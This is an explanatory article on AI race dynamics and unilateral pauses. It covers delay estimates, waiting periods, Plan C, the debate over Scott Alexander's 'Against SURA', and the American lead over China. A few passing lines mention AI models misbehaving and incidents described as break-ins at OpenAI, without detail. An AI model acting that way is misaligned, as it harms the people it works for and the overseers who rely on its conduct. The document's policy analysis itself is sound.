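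Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only unskilled teams take big risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be unskilled.

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a reason to take more risks. This is a problem for proposals that companies monitor each other's pauses, since the monitoring may also reveal how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

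In the model, if µ is 1 and one of the five teams drops out before anyone knows the teams' skills, the chance of disaster in the last row falls from 67% to 61%. If the leader drops out once everyone knows the ranking, the chance stays at 67% on average, because the second team's lead over the third is on average as large as the leader's lead was over the second. The leader's exit raises the chance of disaster if its lead was unusually large and lowers it if the others were close behind.

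These results come from a very simple model. Every team has the same values, so there is no especially careless rival, and each team chooses its precautions once, so nobody can pause and resume. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry.

### How long a lone pause delays progress

Suppose the leading AI developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months, while the rival continues at its usual pace. The rival reaches the leader's level after four months and is two months past it when the pause ends. Without the pause, the leader would have been six months past that level. The pause has therefore delayed the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI that anyone has, by four months, and the former leader is now two months behind.

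If rivals don't change their pace, the delay equals the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter. But they probably would change it. The table shows the delay at the end of the same six-month pause under four hypothetical responses by rivals.

| What the rivals do | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|
| **Continue at the same pace** | 4 months |
| **Go half as fast once they have nobody ahead to copy** | 5 months |
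| **Hire the leader's staff and go 20% faster throughout** | 2.8 months |
| **Pause for six months too** | 6 months |

In the hiring case, if the rival stays 20% faster, the remaining delay disappears 14 months after the pause ends, and from then on the frontier is further along than it would have been without the pause. In the copying case, the delay grows, reaching a full six months when the former leader retakes the lead two months after it resumes.

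The fourth row assumes that everyone within six months of the leader joins the pause. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Dario Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6–12 months. If the leader were three months ahead of the next American company and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, pausing alone for two years would delay the frontier by three months. The delay would be nine months if all the American companies joined, and the full two years only if the Chinese companies did too.

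Anthropic's lead may be much shorter than three months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique, the pseudonymous writer CA23 expects the company to end up with less than a month to spend on safety. Outsiders can't measure these leads well, because developers also use unreleased models.

### What exactly has to stop

A company can stop one kind of work and continue the rest, as Anthropic did when it delayed only the pretraining of its next model for six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the delay probably still used up far less than six weeks of Anthropic's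 lead.

Amodei's proposed waiting period has a larger effect in the same simulation. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate that research about two months later than it otherwise would, and the date when it could do nearly all office work would move back by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first date by about two weeks and the second by about four.

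*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delay is longer than the wait because developers wait again with each new model. It is still modest because they can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates don't confirm Lifland's, because they come from the same forecasting model.

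The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists the ability to hold back as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.) A company gains little by stopping training if it leaves its safety researchers with nothing new to do.

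### The argument for keeping careful companies ahead

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined SURA as the view that companies worried about AI should stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also holds that their worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes this definition and summarizes Alexander's argument before answering it.

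Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so his fallback is Plan C. As the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the safety-minded companies first widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they pause together and work on making one system safe. They then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. A company that stops today gives up the lead this plan needs.

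The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also opposes stopping alone. He argues that precautions are expensive, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This matches the version of the 2013 model in which the leader's precautions grow with its lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.)

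A company that is three months ahead can use that time only once, either now or later. Plan C saves it for the end, when researchers could study models very close to the dangerous ones. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early supports waiting, because a month of research is worth more when researchers can learn more from the models. But waiting works only if the company keeps its lead, recognises the right moment and stops. If CA23 is right about Anthropic, Plan C would provide a few weeks at most.

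A developer has to go faster to widen its lead. If its rivals speed up in response, everyone reaches the dangerous stage sooner, with less safety research done.

### Buterin's objection and Alexander's reply

Buterin thinks Plan C breaks a moral rule that Alexander himself used to defend: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one and should therefore win the race. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalistic calls to win it, since in both cases a small group decides that it is the good side and speeds up.

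Alexander answered that he does favour bargains in which everyone holds back, preferably a mutual pause that includes governments, or else a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he rejects pressing the better side to give up when bargaining fails. He compared this to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

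In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

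The two sets of comparisons differ in how dangerous the better side's own project is. Ukraine's army would not endanger everyone by winning, but a careful company's AI might. Suppose the careful company's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's 20%, and each company is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 15% if the careful company stays in the race and 20% if it leaves. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 20% whether the careful company stays or leaves.

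Alexander's argument is therefore a version of the leakage argument. It justifies staying in the race only if rivals would continue and the careful company's greater safety reduces the danger by more than its presence adds.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked only the weakest form of stopping alone. In the version Irving prefers, a leading company announces that it has stopped training more advanced models. It might also stop smaller experiments aimed at making AI more capable. It moves the staff to alignment research and product work instead of dismissing them. If no other company pauses in response, it resumes training.

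A pause by one company is easier to organise than a joint one, because the company can define it to fit its own teams and refine the definition later with others. Keeping its staff employed during the pause makes it harder for rivals to hire them, and having them work on products helps the company keep its customers.

How much a lone pause delays the frontier, and whether the company stays ahead, depend on the size of its lead. If a company three months ahead pauses for two months and nobody follows, it delays the frontier by two months and is still a month ahead. If it was only a month ahead, it delays the frontier by one month and ends up a month behind. Suppose the company with the three-month lead thinks there is a 10% chance that its pause will start a general one lasting two years. The expected delay is then 4.2 months instead of two. The 10% figure is the least certain part of this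 estimate, as in the earlier example of restraint spreading through an industry.

One weakness of a temporary pause by one company is that rivals know it will end if they ignore it, so a company that wants to catch up only has to wait. A conditional commitment, in which a company promises to stop if the others do, avoids this problem because the company gives up nothing until they agree. Irving replies that such promises are not necessarily easier to get. They require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do.

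Mowshowitz's view is closer to Irving's than to the one Alexander attacked. He thinks an extreme campaign for stopping could harm Plan C, but he tentatively expects moderate versions to help even that plan. He also agrees that a global pause may well fail, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. Much of the dispute is therefore about how hard to push for a pause and whom to pressure.

### The lead over China

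Amodei argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own figures, using up the whole lead would usually add a year at most. A second year would require China to slow down as well.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's trial pause carried out by a country. It has the same weakness, but with a longer lead the country could pause for longer before falling behind.

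The argument about China also assumes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those unimportant, he adds, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

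A developer that accepts Amodei's view of China could still pause for a few months, since other American companies would stay ahead of Chinese ones in the meantime. The American lead limits how long the whole industry can stop, but it is a poor reason for one company to refuse a short pause.

### Evidence on the disputed facts

It is hard to judge how much safer the careful companies are. CA23 is very critical of Anthropic's strategy but concedes that Anthropic's current models misbehave less than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That counts in Alexander's favour. But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's break-ins, though less severe. None of this is much evidence of how a far more capable system from either company would behave.

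Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that resigning and raising the alarm works. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic got attention, but one employee's resignation is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole company stopped.

The evidence on whether rivals would follow is mixed. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators, but in a weaker form. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that score better than the limit until they understood AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but prefers other limits, partly because companies could manipulate the score.

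Pachocki's proposal suggests that OpenAI might accept a limit that also bound its rivals, but it does not show whether OpenAI would follow a company that stopped by itself. OpenAI's training halt in August is not a good test either, because the company was responding to its own accidents and test results. A trial pause of the kind Irving describes would provide better evidence. Even if every rival ignored it, other developers would learn something about what to expect before deciding whether to try one themselves.
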